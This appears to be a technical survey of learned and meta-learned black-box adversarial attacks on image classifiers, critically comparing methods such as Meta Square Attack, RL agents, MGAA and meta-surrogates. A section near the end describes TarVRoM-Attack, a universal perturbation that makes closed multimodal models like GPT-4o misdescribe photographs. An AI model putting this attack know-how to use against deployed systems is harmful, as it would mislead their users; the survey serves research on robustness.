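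The CIFAR-10 comparison with TREMBA is unreliable. Yin and colleagues say they retrained the rival methods with their own surrogate, but their TREMBA figures are identical to those in the CG-Attack paper. Their untargeted figures for MCG with CG-Attack also differ between tables. On ResNet-PreAct-110, for example, the mean is 112.3 queries in the main results and 41.8 in the comparison with TREMBA.

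In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among score-based attacks. They run every method in a common codebase, which removes some of these inconsistencies, but the benchmark is not independent because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote the MCG and CG-Attack papers. They also find that several attacks that use surrogates are more efficient than those that do not. These include P-RGF and CG-Attack, neither of which uses meta-learning.

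### When the surrogate is the target

An attacker could run projected gradient descent on the surrogate instead of training a generator, then send the resulting image to the target. Yin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 100 descent steps and no feedback from the target.

When the target was the same ResNet-50, gradient descent fooled it on 100% of images and the generator fooled it on 74%. When the target was a ResNet-18, gradient descent succeeded on 35.5% of images and the generator on 56.8%.

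Yin and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Gradient descent tailors the perturbation to one image on one network, including quirks that other networks do not share. The generator uses the same weights for many images, so it favours patterns that work widely. It does 26 percentage points worse than gradient descent when the surrogate is a perfect copy of the target, which a black-box attacker will almost never have, and 21 points better when the surrogate is not a perfect copy.

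The explanation is plausible, but the test result could have two other causes. First, the ImageNet generator can produce only low-frequency patterns, while gradient descent can alter every pixel separately, and smooth patterns may transfer better. Second, plain gradient descent is a weak baseline. With momentum added, it fooled the same ResNet-18 on 56.1% of images, and with both momentum and smoothed gradients, it fooled it on 56.7%, nearly the same as the generator.

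When Yin and colleagues pre-trained the generator on the output of these stronger attacks, its success rate rose to 62.6% and 66.4%. On a WRN-50, however, the attack with momentum and smoothing succeeded on 62.3% of images by itself, while the generator pre-trained on its output succeeded on only 58.3%.

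## Learning how to search

A search rule determines what an attacker tries next, based on how earlier tries turned out. It doesn't predict the target's gradient or scores, or which perturbation will fool it. Its inputs can be as simple as the number of queries so far and the share of recent changes that helped. These inputs mean the same thing for any classifier, image size or set of classes, so a rule learned on one network has a fair chance of working on another.

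### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced a random search that uses neither gradient estimates nor a surrogate. Under an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, each iteration takes one query:

1. Read the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position for the square and a random sign for each of the three colour channels.
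3. Inside the square, set every value in a channel to its original value plus or minus $\epsilon$, depending on the sign.
4. Query the target with the new image. Keep the square if the margin loss falls, and undo it otherwise.

Every value is always at the edge of the budget, because the attack starts by covering the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes in random colours. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such stripes.

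The squares matter more than the stripes. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the full attack averaged 73 queries, compared with 91 without the stripes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the stripes but scattered the same number of altered pixels at random, each with its own sign, the average rose to 401. They explain the squares' advantage by the fact that convolutional networks process images in small square windows. Of all shapes with a given area, a square contains the most complete windows. With 3×3 windows, for example, a 6×6 square contains 16, a 4×9 rectangle 14 and a 2×18 strip none.

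With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack failed on fewer images than Bandits and needed far fewer queries. It averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, compared with 957, 727 and 394 for Bandits. In an L2 version, all the pixels share one budget, so the attack removes the perturbation from one random square and uses the freed budget on another.

The schedule in step 1 is the part that needs hand-tuning. The first square covers a fraction $p$ of the image, and in a 10,000-query attack, $p$ halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If $p$ starts at 0.05 on a 224×224 photograph, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. For shorter attacks, the original schedule scales the halving points down in proportion. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that includes Square Attack, starts with larger squares and does not scale the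 halving points. After 100 queries of a 500-query attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the original schedule is down to 3×3 squares, while AutoAttack's is still at 14×14. Neither schedule adjusts to how well the attack is going.

### Two small controllers

Meta Square Attack, by Yatsura and colleagues, keeps the stripes, the random positions and the rule for keeping or undoing a square. Two small networks, called controllers, replace the size schedule and the uniform choice of colour. Write $\omega$ for their weights, $A_\omega$ for the attack that uses them and $v$ for the perturbation it ends with. The aim is to find

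$$\omega^* = \arg\max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim A_\omega}\ L(f,x,y,v),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss of classifier $f$ on the altered image. The averages run over classifiers, labelled images and the attack's own random draws.

The size controller has two hidden layers of ten units each, or about 150 adjustable numbers in all. Its first input is the time, $\log_2(1+t/5000)$ after $t$ queries. Its second is a running average of recent success:

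$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25}, \qquad R_0 = 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results lose weight in the average. Dividing by 0.25 keeps the average around 1 when a quarter of the squares succeed.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the average is 1 after 500 queries. If the next square fails, the average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it succeeds, the average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so one success moves the average three times as far as one failure. Twenty failures in a row would lower it from 1 to 0.12.

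The controller turns the time input, here 0.14, and the success average into a single number $a$, which sets the side length of the next square:

$$s = 1 + (s_{\max}-1)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

rounded down. If the network gives $a = -1.1$ after the failure and $a = -0.8$ after the success, then with a maximum side of 32 pixels the next square is 8×8 in the first case and 10×10 in the second.

The colour controller chooses among eight colours, one for each combination of signs in the three channels. Each colour has its own success average, which changes only when the attack draws that colour. One small network scores each colour from the time and that colour's average, and every colour keeps a minimum probability of being drawn. Because all the colours share this network, it can favour colours that are doing well in the current attack, but not a particular colour such as black.

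### Training through a random search

Training the controllers by gradient descent means running a whole attack and differentiating the final loss with respect to $\omega$. But the side length of each square is rounded, so a tiny change in $a$ usually leaves it unchanged and the derivative is zero. Yatsura and colleagues therefore allow fractional squares during training. They paint a core with an odd whole-number width in full and blend the new colour into a border one pixel wide. For example, a square of side 4 becomes a 3×3 core with edges at half strength and corners at a quarter. The total is 9 + 12 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 16, the area of a real 4×4 square. A slightly larger $s$ gives a slightly stronger border, so the loss changes smoothly.

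For the colours, training uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which draws one colour when computing the loss but differentiates as if it had blended all eight.

A second obstacle is the length of the attack. Backpropagating through hundreds of random steps, each with an all-or-nothing decision to keep or undo a square, gives gradients that are extremely noisy and can vanish or explode. Yatsura and colleagues use a greedy gradient instead:

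$$g = \frac1T\sum_f\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \nabla_\omega L\big(f,x,y,\Pi_\epsilon(v_t+\delta_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\delta_{t+1}$ is the next proposed change and $T$ is the number of iterations. The current perturbation $v_t$ also depends on $\omega$, since the controllers chose the earlier squares, but the calculation treats it as fixed.

This makes the training short-sighted. Suppose a small square would raise the loss by 0.10 now but leave only 0.02 to gain at the next step, while a large one would raise it by 0.08 now and leave another 0.08 to gain. The large square is better over the two steps, 0.16 to 0.12, but the greedy gradient favours the small one. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge this bias but found that the method works reasonably well. In practice their training loss counts only improvements, because the attack undoes a bad square and wastes only the query used to test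 it.

The only training classifier, the ResNet-18, had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, which makes a network harder to fool. Each training attack ran for 1,000 queries, so the controllers' time input never exceeded 0.26 during training, and they have to extrapolate in longer attacks.

### Results on other classifiers

Yatsura and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Their main targets were 16 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They also attacked two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet models of the same kind, using the CIFAR-10 controllers unchanged. For an L2 budget, they trained a new size controller, reused the colour controller and tested five CIFAR-10 models.

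Each cell gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under the original schedule, AutoAttack's schedule and Meta Square Attack, in that order. The first and last rows are averages over their models.

| Targets and budget | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 models, L-infinity 8/255 | 74.0, 72.9, 68.6 | 68.6, 68.7, 64.6 | 61.9, 63.3, 60.3 | 58.6, 60.3, 58.2 |
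| CIFAR-100, first WideResNet, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.3, 41.3, 37.8 | 38.7, 37.6, 35.5 | 33.9, 35.0, 33.1 | 32.3, 32.7, 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, second WideResNet, L-infinity 8/255 | 48.9, 47.5, 42.6 | 42.3, 42.8, 37.8 | 33.6, 35.9, 32.5 | 30.5, 32.5, 30.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, L-infinity 4/255 | 50.6, 45.2, 43.3 | 48.1, 43.5, 41.7 | 43.9, 41.0, 39.1 | 40.3, 39.0, 37.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.8, 54.6, 52.5 | 57.2, 52.8, 50.8 | 52.9, 50.3, 48.0 | 48.6, 48.1, 45.8 |
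| CIFAR-10, 5 models, L2 0.5 | 86.7, 84.3, 83.7 | 85.3, 82.8, 82.3 | 82.8, 80.9, 79.3 | 80.3, 79.2, 77.5 |

On the 16 CIFAR-10 models, Meta Square Attack is as effective with 500 queries as either hand-made schedule is with 1,000. Its lead over the better schedule on each model is between 3.1 and 5.6 percentage points at 500 queries, but between −0.1 and 1.0 points at 5,000. This decline would be expected if the learned rule mainly avoids wasting early queries, although the controllers are also extrapolating by 5,000 queries.

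The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern. On ImageNet, the lead over AutoAttack's schedule is about two points for most budgets and does not shrink. This lead is less certain because the standard errors are around one point, compared with about a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10.

Under the L2 budget, Yatsura and colleagues report an improvement of about three points over the original schedule. The lead over AutoAttack's stronger schedule is only about half a point up to 1,000 queries and 1.7 points at 5,000. The size controller trained for L-infinity did no better overall than AutoAttack's schedule when used by itself under L2, so the rule for sizing squares depends on the kind of budget.

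The largest gains came from targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. In the targeted rows below, robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and that the attack failed to move to the chosen class. Each cell gives the result for the original schedule, then for Meta Square Attack.

| Attack and target | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
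|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 8.8 → 2.9 | 5.1 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 2.8 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Untargeted, Inception-v3 | 16.6 → 10.2 | 6.1 → 5.1 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 76.9 → 67.1 | 75.1 → 52.0 | 62.5 → 27.8 | 34.4 → 12.1 |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 74.5 → 62.5 | 72.2 → 45.2 | 51.5 → 16.5 | 17.4 → 3.5 |
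| Targeted, Inception-v3 | 77.5 → 74.4 | 76.4 → 70.6 | 70.9 → 60.1 | 59.8 → 49.5 |

The ResNet-50 starts with an accuracy of 77.3%, so the success rate of targeted attacks at 2,500 queries rises from 19% to 64%. The controllers had trained only on untargeted attacks, so the transfer is impressive. But the baseline may be weak, because its first square covers just 1% of the image and the compressed schedule then shrinks it quickly. The comparison leaves out AutoAttack's larger squares, which had done much better than the original schedule on the other ImageNet models.

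All of these targets are convolutional networks, for which the stripes were designed. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) found that ordinary Square Attack used a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 but 102 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They attribute the difference to the stripes. Meta Square Attack starts with the same stripes, and its controllers can only affect later steps, so it probably has the same weakness on transformers.

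### What the controllers learned

To see what the size controller does, Yatsura and colleagues fed it artificial attacks with a constant success rate. The squares always shrink over time, as in the hand-made schedules, but they shrink more slowly when the success rate is high. This makes sense because, if large squares still help, the coarse pattern is not finished and it is too early to work on fine detail.

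In a second test, they picked a hidden schedule of ideal sizes and made squares succeed 40% of the time at or below the ideal size and 10% above it. The controller followed the schedule fairly well, even when the ideal size stayed constant or fell in a straight line, neither of which resembles a real attack. It had evidently learned to respond to success rather than just memorising a better schedule.

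The colour controller favoured black and white. On one CIFAR-10 model it drew each about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a uniform choice. It drew blue and yellow at about the uniform rate, which leaves roughly 10% each for the other four colours. Black and white squares push all three channels in the same direction, so this model seems more sensitive to brightness than to hue.

On one robust WideResNet, the size controller helped in a short attack and the colour controller helped slightly in a long one. With 500 queries, the size controller alone cut robust accuracy to 76.9%, from 80.0% with AutoAttack's schedule. Adding the colour controller made no difference this early, when each colour's average is still based on few tries. With 5,000 queries, the size controller alone reached 67.6%, no better than the original schedule's 67.5%, and adding the colour controller to either schedule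 lowered robust accuracy to 67.2%.

### A learned optimiser

Random search is only one kind of rule that a network can learn. Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, kept the estimated gradients of earlier attacks but learned how to use them. Their attack has two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One turns the latest gradient estimate into a change to the image. The other sets how widely the next random directions vary along each coordinate:

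$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \text{UpdateRNN}(\hat g_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = \text{QueryRNN}(\hat g_{t-1},\, x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}).$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the gradient estimate and $\Sigma_t$ holds the variances for sampling. If a coordinate has recently had large gradients or large changes, the attack samples more widely along it. This makes the estimate more accurate for the coordinates that matter, but it can trap the search in a poor region. To avoid this, the attack samples all coordinates equally with probability 1/2.

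Both networks have just ten hidden units. They run separately on every coordinate with the same weights, so the optimiser works at any image size. Each coordinate has its own memory, which lets the first network smooth out noise in successive estimates, much as Adam does.

Ruan and colleagues trained these networks on 20 attack steps at a time and gave later losses more weight. This takes more account of later steps than the greedy gradient of Meta Square Attack does, but it requires the classifier's gradients during training. They suggest that an attacker without those gradients could estimate them one coordinate at a time. For CIFAR-10, a training run of 200 steps on one image would then take more than 1.2 million queries, so in practice the attacker needs a surrogate to train on.

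In their main tests, they trained the optimiser on 100 images and attacked 100 others on the same classifier, separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the same number of queries per step, the loss fell faster and further than with three hand-designed optimisers, including a zeroth-order version of Adam. The main results are loss curves, which are hard to compare with results for attacks measured by success rate and query count.

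Fine-tuning the optimiser from the MNIST attack on CIFAR-10 made it perform as well as one trained on CIFAR-10 from the start. But learned optimisers did not transfer easily when the ratio between gradients and useful step sizes changed, and their steps had to be rescaled for each new kind of problem. Meta Square Attack avoids this problem because its controllers' input records only whether a square helped, not by how much.

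### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn more reward in the long run. In an attack, the state is the current image with the target's scores, the action is a change to the image, and the reward is progress towards a wrong label. The agent does not need to differentiate through the attack, and it can learn to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

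*Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks* (Kulkarni, 2018) is an early example of learned search. The agent begins by altering random sets of pixels. It receives a positive reward if the label has changed by the end of the attack and a negative reward if it has not. With experience, it learns to alter only a small part of the image. The agent trains against the target model itself, using the class probabilities that the model returns.

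*Robustness with Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar et al., 2023) introduces RLAB, an attack that can add noise to sensitive regions of an image and remove noise it added earlier. In L2 attacks on ImageNet with a 100% success rate, it used 42% fewer queries than Square Attack against ResNet-50, 32% fewer against Inception-v3 and 31% fewer against VGG-16. These figures are averages for each network, and none comes from an agent trained on one network and used on another. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) presents a later version that also accepts other kinds of distortion.

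*Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma and Feng, 2025) introduces QTRL, which trains an agent to modify a compressed code of the image. An autoencoder produces the code, each action raises or lowers one number in the code by a fixed amount, and the decoder turns the result back into an image for the target. The agent first learns only to fool the target. In a second phase, it also earns reward for keeping the image similar to the original. Images it fails on go into a pool for extra practice.

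The reported query counts are tiny. On CIFAR-10, QTRL fooled a ResNet-32 on 99.5% of images with an average of 4.65 queries and a VGG-19 on 99.7% with 4.25. But these figures exclude the training, in which the agent queries the same target over and over, with a separate agent for each class of image. Ma and Feng give a formula for the number of images at which the training pays for itself:

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{query}}\,(Q_{\text{baseline}}-Q_{\text{QTRL}})},$$

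where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training, $C_{\text{query}}$ is the cost of one query, and the two $Q$s are average queries per image. If training took 100,000 queries and a rival attack needed 105 queries per image against QTRL's 5, the attacker would have to alter 1,000 images to break even.

The images also differ substantially from the originals. QTRL enforces similarity through its reward instead of a strict L2 or L-infinity budget, and its CIFAR-10 images score only about 0.75 on a structural similarity index where identical images score 1. Some of the difference may come from the autoencoder, which blurs an image even before the agent changes anything. In Ma and Feng's transfer test, images made for one of the two networks fooled the other more than 98% of the time. The test transferred finished images rather than the agent, and such a high rate more likely reflects large changes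 to the images than a general search rule.

Krone and colleagues object that a separate training phase departs from the usual aim of a black-box attack, which is to alter each image independently with as few queries as possible. The objection is strongest when the agent has to train on the target. An agent trained on surrogates could exclude its training queries from the count, as Meta Square Attack does.

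In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) mention that possibility but trained their agents on the targets. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a ViT-B/16, with separate versions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At each step the agent chooses five of the 3,072 pixel values and changes each by up to 0.05. The main version of the attack keeps a change only if it lowers the target's confidence in the true class, and limits the L2 norm of the total change to 0.3.

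On CIFAR-10, the agents trained on 5,000 images and did about as well on 5,000 new ones. Their success rates and mean query counts on the new images are below, alongside those of Square Attack at the same budget.

| Target | CIFAR-10, agent | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | SVHN, agent | SVHN, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 |
| VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 |
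| ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 |

The agent has the higher success rate in four of the six cases, a modest advantage given that it trained against the same network it attacks. Domico and colleagues' headline result is up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. It comes from testing a second version of the agent on VGG-16 and SVHN. This version has no fixed distortion budget, only a reward for keeping changes small. Its successful images had an average L2 distortion of 0.42, well above the 0.30 allowed to Square Attack. With equal distortion budgets, the agent's success rate on that target is 12 percentage points higher, and it uses 7% fewer queries.

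Each agent in the study attacked only the classifier it had trained on. Domico and colleagues suggest that a trained agent fine-tuned on a new target would learn faster than one starting from scratch, but they leave the experiment to future work.

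## Meta-training for attacks that send no queries

A transfer attack sends the target only the finished image. The attacker cannot fine-tune a network on the target's scores or undo a step that made the attack less effective, so it must rely entirely on prior training.

Meta Attack's gradient predictor performs poorly without queries. In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) tested it this way on five ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. It succeeded on 32% to 44% of images, compared with 49% to 64% for plain projected gradient descent on surrogates. Methods designed for transfer instead use meta-learning to simulate the transfer, building a perturbation on one network and checking it on another.

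### Rehearsing on a pool of classifiers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, rehearse while they build each adversarial image. Their method, MGAA, uses a pool of ten classifiers and runs for 40 iterations:

1. Draw six classifiers at random from the pool.
2. Average the logits of five of them and take several gradient steps from the current image, as in an attack with full access to the weights.
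3. From the image this produces, take one more step along the gradient of the sixth classifier, which stands in for the unseen target.
4. Return to the image from the start of the iteration and add only the step from the sixth classifier.

With $x_i$ for the current image, $x_i'$ for the image after the temporary steps and $x_i''$ for the image after the final one, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (x_i'' - x_i').$$

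Each temporary step changes a pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and each step that the attack keeps changes it by 0.4. Forty kept steps add up to 16, the full L-infinity budget. With eight temporary steps, the attack tries changes of up to 8 before it keeps a change of 0.4.

A Taylor expansion gives the reason for looking ahead. Let $L_6$ be the sixth classifier's loss, which the attack tries to raise, and let $g_{1:5}$ and $g_6$ be the gradients of the group and of the sixth classifier. For one temporary step of size $\alpha$,

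$$L_6(x+\alpha g_{1:5}) \approx L_6(x) + \alpha\, g_{1:5}\cdot g_6 .$$

The last term is large where the gradients agree, so increasing the whole expression favours images on which the same change harms all six networks. MGAA does not differentiate through the temporary steps, so, like first-order MAML, it gets only part of this effect.

MGAA trains no network and carries nothing over from one image to the next. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues describe it as only inspired by meta-learning. It can be combined with any gradient-based attack, and they tested it with three: MIM, which adds momentum; DIM, which also resizes and pads the image at random; and TI-DIM, which also smooths the gradient.

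The ImageNet test used 1,000 photographs and six held-out target models, four of them defended. The table gives success rates on the two undefended models, first without MGAA and then with it.

| Attack | NASNet, untargeted | MobileNetV2, untargeted | NASNet, targeted | MobileNetV2, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 92.6% → 96.0% | 94.1% → 96.9% | 6.9% → 19.9% | 6.8% → 19.1% |
| DIM | 98.0% → 99.9% | 98.3% → 99.8% | 32.4% → 65.5% | 30.4% → 62.7% |
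| TI-DIM | 97.5% → 99.4% | 97.5% → 99.5% | 23.7% → 40.7% | 14.5% → 24.5% |

With ten surrogates and a budget of 16/255, untargeted attacks already worked well without meta-training. Meta-training improved targeted attacks much more, although the MobileNetV2 target is a wider version of a network in the surrogate pool. On CIFAR-10, with seven held-out targets and a budget of 8/255, the ordinary attacks already succeeded on more than 98% of images against both undefended targets, which left little room for improvement.

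MGAA also takes more computation. Untargeted TI-DIM took 19 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, and the version with MGAA took 67. With only ten iterations, the MGAA version took 21 seconds and still beat the full-length TI-DIM by 1.5 points on both ordinary targets. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since running DIM for 40 iterations instead of ten barely changed its results on most targets. The paper doesn't compare targeted attacks at equal running times.

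To show that meta-training works as intended, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared the perturbations with the gradients of three held-out networks. The cosine similarity was higher with MGAA (0.07 to 0.11) than without it (−0.10 to −0.07). But TI-DIM fooled over 96% of images on the same networks with a negative cosine similarity, so the measure is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer.

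### A surrogate trained to be attacked

Qin and colleagues moved the rehearsal into a training phase. They train a new network, the meta-surrogate, so that perturbations computed on it fool the attacker's other surrogates. Write $M_\theta$ for the meta-surrogate, $A(M_\theta,x,y)$ for the adversarial image that an attack on it produces, and $F_1,\dots,F_N$ for the other surrogates. The aim is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta,x,y)),\,y\big),$$

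where $L$ is cross-entropy. The inner level attacks an image using the meta-surrogate's gradient, and the outer level changes the meta-surrogate's weights so that the next such attack does more damage elsewhere. Nothing in the objective rewards $M_\theta$ for classifying images correctly. In effect it is a perturbation generator whose output is its input gradient.

Training needs the derivative of the finished adversarial image with respect to $\theta$. Ordinary projected gradient descent under an L-infinity budget blocks it, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Qin and colleagues replace the sign during training with a sum of three terms:

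$$\frac{g}{\sum_j |g_j|} \;+\; 0.01\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{g}{\text{mean}_j|g_j|}\Big) \;+\; 0.01\cdot\text{sign}(g).$$

The arctan term is a smooth version of the sign function. It is about 0.94 for a gradient entry ten times the average size and 0.06 for one a tenth of the average. Its derivative is never zero, so training can backpropagate through it. This means differentiating a gradient, so the method needs second derivatives, as MAML does. Once training ends, the attacker goes back to ordinary projected gradient descent.

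The arctan term has a large effect despite its small coefficient. On a CIFAR-10 image, the first term divides the gradient among 3,072 coordinates, so it contributes 0.0003 to an average entry, while the arctan term contributes 0.005. Removing the arctan term lowered success on the five ordinary targets by 17 to 36 percentage points, compared with less than two for removing the sign term.

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues trained the meta-surrogate on eight networks from the ResNet, SE-ResNet and MobileNet families. They held out eight other networks as targets, three of them adversarially trained. With a budget of 15/255, the attack succeeded on 91% to 98% of images for the five ordinary targets, compared with 70% to 86% for projected gradient descent with momentum. The next best method was AEG, a generator trained together with a classifier that is trained to resist it, which succeeded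 on 86% to 93%. With a budget of 8/255, the meta-surrogate's rates fell to between 58% and 80%, and AEG's to between 50% and 67%.

The ImageNet results depend heavily on the surrogates. Each cell below gives the best rival attack's success rate, followed by the meta-surrogate's.

| Surrogates used in training | Target: Inception-v3 | Target: Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | n/a | 69.0%, 90.9% |
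| ResNet-152 | 76.2%, 70.7% | 73.3%, 77.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 78.2%, 44.7% | 70.7%, 41.7% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | 86.9%, 90.4% | 84.3%, 94.3% |

Qin and colleagues suspect that the meta-surrogate's small ResNet design was poorly suited to learning to attack Inception-ResNet-v2. Switching to an Inception design raised the two rates to 64.3% and 51.7%, still well below those of the best competing method. An attacker who gets no feedback could not directly detect such a failure on the target.

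Training on ImageNet took 200,000 iterations in three stages of increasing resolution, because training at full resolution from the start was slow and unstable. Each attack then takes only ten gradient steps on a small network. MGAA needs no training but requires a long computation for every image.

### Tuning the starting point and the surrogate

Later methods use fewer networks for meta-training. Fang et al. (2022), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, use only one surrogate. They randomly alter its backpropagation, which changes its gradients but not its predictions, and treat each combination of altered network and altered image as a task. They report a transfer success rate 12.85% higher than earlier methods.

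*Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced BETAK, which learns a starting perturbation by testing attacks on a stand-in for the target. Its successor, BMAT, from *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), also changes the surrogate. At each step of a trial attack, BMAT updates the perturbation to fool the surrogate and the surrogate's weights to resist the perturbation. It then measures the result on a second network and adjusts the starting point to increase that network's loss. After a few rounds, it runs an ordinary attack from the learned starting point, and it restores the surrogate's original weights before the next batch of images.

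With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten unseen ImageNet classifiers, BMAT raised the average success rate of an attack with momentum and random resizing from 39.5% to 49.4%, and the time per image from 0.35 to 1.6 seconds. BMAT also used a second network, an Inception-v3 that the baseline lacked, but this made almost no difference to the average, since a version that used randomly varied copies of the ResNet-50 instead reached 49.3%.

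At an equal number of backward passes, BMAT averaged a 15.0% success rate, BETAK 12.1% and plain projected gradient descent 8.0%. These are low rates for 2026. BMAT averaged 22.5% on ordinary convolutional networks, 11.3% on transformers and 8.8% on convolutional networks trained with adversarial examples to resist attack. Across 24 combinations of BMAT with existing attacks, the success rate on the vision transformer ViT never exceeded 17%. Meta-training on ordinary convolutional networks seems to prepare an attack mainly for other networks of that type.

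### One pattern for closed multimodal models

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) applies the Reptile-trained starting pattern to commercial models that describe images in words. The attacker picks a target image, such as a photograph of a cat, and wants one perturbation that makes the model describe any photograph as if it showed that cat. The attack, TarVRoM-Attack, trains on open image encoders and pushes the features of 20 photographs towards those of several crops of the target at once, including one around the region that gets most of the encoder's attention. It gives more weight to the parts of a photograph that already resemble the target.

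The test used 100 target images, a budget of 16/255 and photographs not used to make the perturbation. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the captions of the altered photograph and the target image above 0.3. Each cell gives two success rates, first from a blank start and then from the learned starting pattern.

| Training epochs per target | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
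|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% → 54.7% | 22.0% → 49.0% | 4.3% → 11.8% |
| 100 | 42.3% → 56.3% | 39.0% → 53.3% | 9.3% → 12.5% |
| 200 | 48.0% → 59.7% | 44.0% → 56.7% | 9.7% → 11.7% |
| 300 | 52.0% → 61.7% | 49.0% → 56.7% | 10.0% → 15.0% |

Fifty epochs starting from the learned pattern work at least as well as 300 from a blank start. However, these counts exclude the training of the pattern itself, and the published procedure trains it on the same targets it later attacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on those targets, although the paper reports that the pattern also works well for new ones.

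No attack in the comparison worked well on Claude. TarVRoM-Attack succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the photographs used to make the perturbation. The best attack that tailors a perturbation to each photograph succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 93% on GPT-4o. Claude may process images less like the open encoders do, which would make a transfer attack less effective. The 0.3 threshold is also lenient. Only 9.9% of GPT-4o's captions contained all three keywords chosen for the target image. All three models have since been superseded.

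### Learned mixtures of existing attacks

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) learns how to combine ten existing attacks. Each stage runs all ten on the current image, averages their outputs and the unchanged image using learned weights that sum to 1, and passes the result to the next stage. Three stages require only 33 learned weights. The training loss adds the classifier's confidence in the true class to a penalty for visible change, measured by structural similarity.

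The attack weights that DASH learned on one robust classifier gave success rates between 96% and 99.9% on others, even across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But in these tests DASH had full access to each new classifier. All ten attacks use gradients, so at attack time DASH needs the model weights of the target or of a surrogate.

The true transfer test builds the images on a surrogate and sends them to a different classifier. Success rates among four robust CIFAR-100 classifiers ranged from 63% to 95%. With one of the four as the surrogate, DASH did no better than AdvAD, an attack based on diffusion models. A variant that combines query attacks needs no gradients, but it must send queries.

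Some of DASH's strength probably comes from larger perturbations. One stage succeeded on 52% of images on average and two stages on 99%, an improvement Nafi and colleagues attribute to escaping poor local optima. But the second stage starts from an image the first has already altered, so the combined changes can exceed the 7/255 limit for most of the individual attacks. Structural similarity to the original fell from 98.5 to 94.6 out of 100.

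### What the missing feedback costs

The Meta Conditional Generator can attack with or without the target's feedback. On ImageNet, its first attempt failed on many images for which the attack succeeded after follow-up queries. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, a hundred queries cost 24 cents. An attack that sends no queries therefore saves little money compared with an efficient query attack, and it is much less reliable.

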